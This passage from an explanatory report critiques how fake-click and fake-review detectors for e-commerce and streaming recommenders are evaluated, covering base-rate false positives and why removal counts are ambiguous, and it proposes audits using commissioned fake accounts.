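RICD's perfect detection rate is misleading. It scored best when Yu and colleagues set it so loosely that it flagged every click by anyone who had clicked on at least two products. Given the number of customers, at least two thirds of the clicks in the dataset must meet that condition, so filtering with this setting would remove most of the log. The retest also used public biclique code from 2018 and may not reflect how well Li and colleagues' full system works.

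The labels favour detectors that look for groups. The experts searched for fakes in dense groups, so they were less likely to label fakes outside those groups. The researchers also automatically labelled a click as legitimate if the customer or the product had no other clicks. An attacker who used each account only once would therefore have counted as honest.

GFDN's results are much better, but they don't show that it could safely clean the whole log. If 1% of all clicks are fake and the error rates stay the same, only about 42% of the clicks it flags will be fake. On a second dataset, from a public Alibaba competition, it caught 88% of the fakes and, judging by its scores, flagged about 7% of legitimate clicks. The test clicks were also a random tenth of the labelled ones, so the detector had probably trained on other clicks from the same groups of fraudsters, and a new group would be harder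 to recognise.

Yu and colleagues state that GFDN helps Taobao find more attacks at lower cost. Their experiments measured only detection, so they don't show whether removing the flagged clicks took poor products out of recommendations, or how many legitimate products lost useful clicks. The second would be easier to learn from a live test. The platform could compare sales and returns with and without the filter, but if the same fake accounts clicked in both halves of the test, the attack would affect both.

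### Reviews, music streams and other places where removal happens

A platform can remove fake feedback from one part of its service and leave it in another. Under the billing discount that Tolomei and colleagues proposed, an advertiser could still pay 75 cents for an accidental click that had been removed from the model's training data. Conversely, a shop might hide a fake review from customers but keep the associated purchase in its recommender's training data. A music service might exclude fake plays from royalty payments or charts while its recommender still learns from them to associate those songs.

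An announcement that a company has removed fake reviews or streams is not evidence that it has cleaned its training data. The company would also have to say where the removal takes effect and whether it retrains models that have already learned from the fakes. Removing a fake play a month later may fully correct a payment, but the recommender may have recommended the song to genuine listeners during that month. Their plays are real, so a filter for fake plays isn't meant to remove them.

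Review filters are especially hard to check from outside. If a site lets researchers see the reviews it has hidden, they can compare them with the ones it displays, and they might find that the hidden reviews are more extreme or come from newer accounts. But these differences may only reflect the filter's criteria, since honest people also write extreme reviews and open new accounts. If researchers count every hidden review as fake, the filter's false alarm rate is zero by definition.

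Researchers get stronger evidence by finding sellers who openly offer money or free products for reviews, because the offer doesn't depend on the site's filter. Even then, they know which products have purchased reviews but not which of those products' reviews are fake. A product with 40 purchased reviews may also have 200 sincere ones. The sample also leaves out sellers who recruit reviewers privately, who may be the best at avoiding detection.

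Yu and colleagues' second experiment gives some idea of the risk to honest reviewers. They added fake raters to records of how traders on two Bitcoin platforms had rated one another. GFDN caught every fake rater in the tests, but 20% of the accounts it flagged on one platform and 14% on the other were genuine, so hiding every review from a flagged account would have hidden those genuine raters' reviews too. The conditions were artificial, though, because the researchers knew exactly which raters they had planted, and the detector had trained on other raters from the same simulated attack.

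### What a count of removals can show

Companies often have better data on fraud than outsiders do, including payment details and login histories. They also have good reasons to keep their methods secret from attackers. The result is that outsiders may see only the number of removals, which is compatible with very different levels of fraud:

| | Fakes posted | Share caught | Fakes removed | Fakes left |
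|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 80% | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Second year, if there is less fraud | 500,000 | 80% | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Second year, if fakes are better hidden | 1,000,000 | 40% | 400,000 | 600,000 |

The company would report that removals had halved in both versions of the second year, although the number of surviving fakes halved in one and tripled in the other. A rise in removals is just as ambiguous, and the removals will include more honest users if the company has simply lowered its threshold.

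A count of automated clicks would also miss engagement from paid users, which could mislead a recommender just as much. Caixin Global reports that the Chinese search company Baidu banned partners in its advertising network from using automatic clicks, but the news app Qutoutiao got around the rule by paying users for their engagement. Paid users are harder to detect by their devices or typing speed, because they are real people using real phones.

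A better measure would use hired attackers, like those on Taobao. If a company commissions 500 fake accounts without telling its fraud team and the filter catches 400, the detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The company could publish that figure without revealing how the filter works, and repeat the test each year to find out whether fewer removals mean less fraud. The result would apply only to attacks like the ones the company commissioned, and Yu and colleagues found that such simulations take a lot of money and resources. The company would still need to check a random sample of removals to estimate how many honest users the filter had caught.
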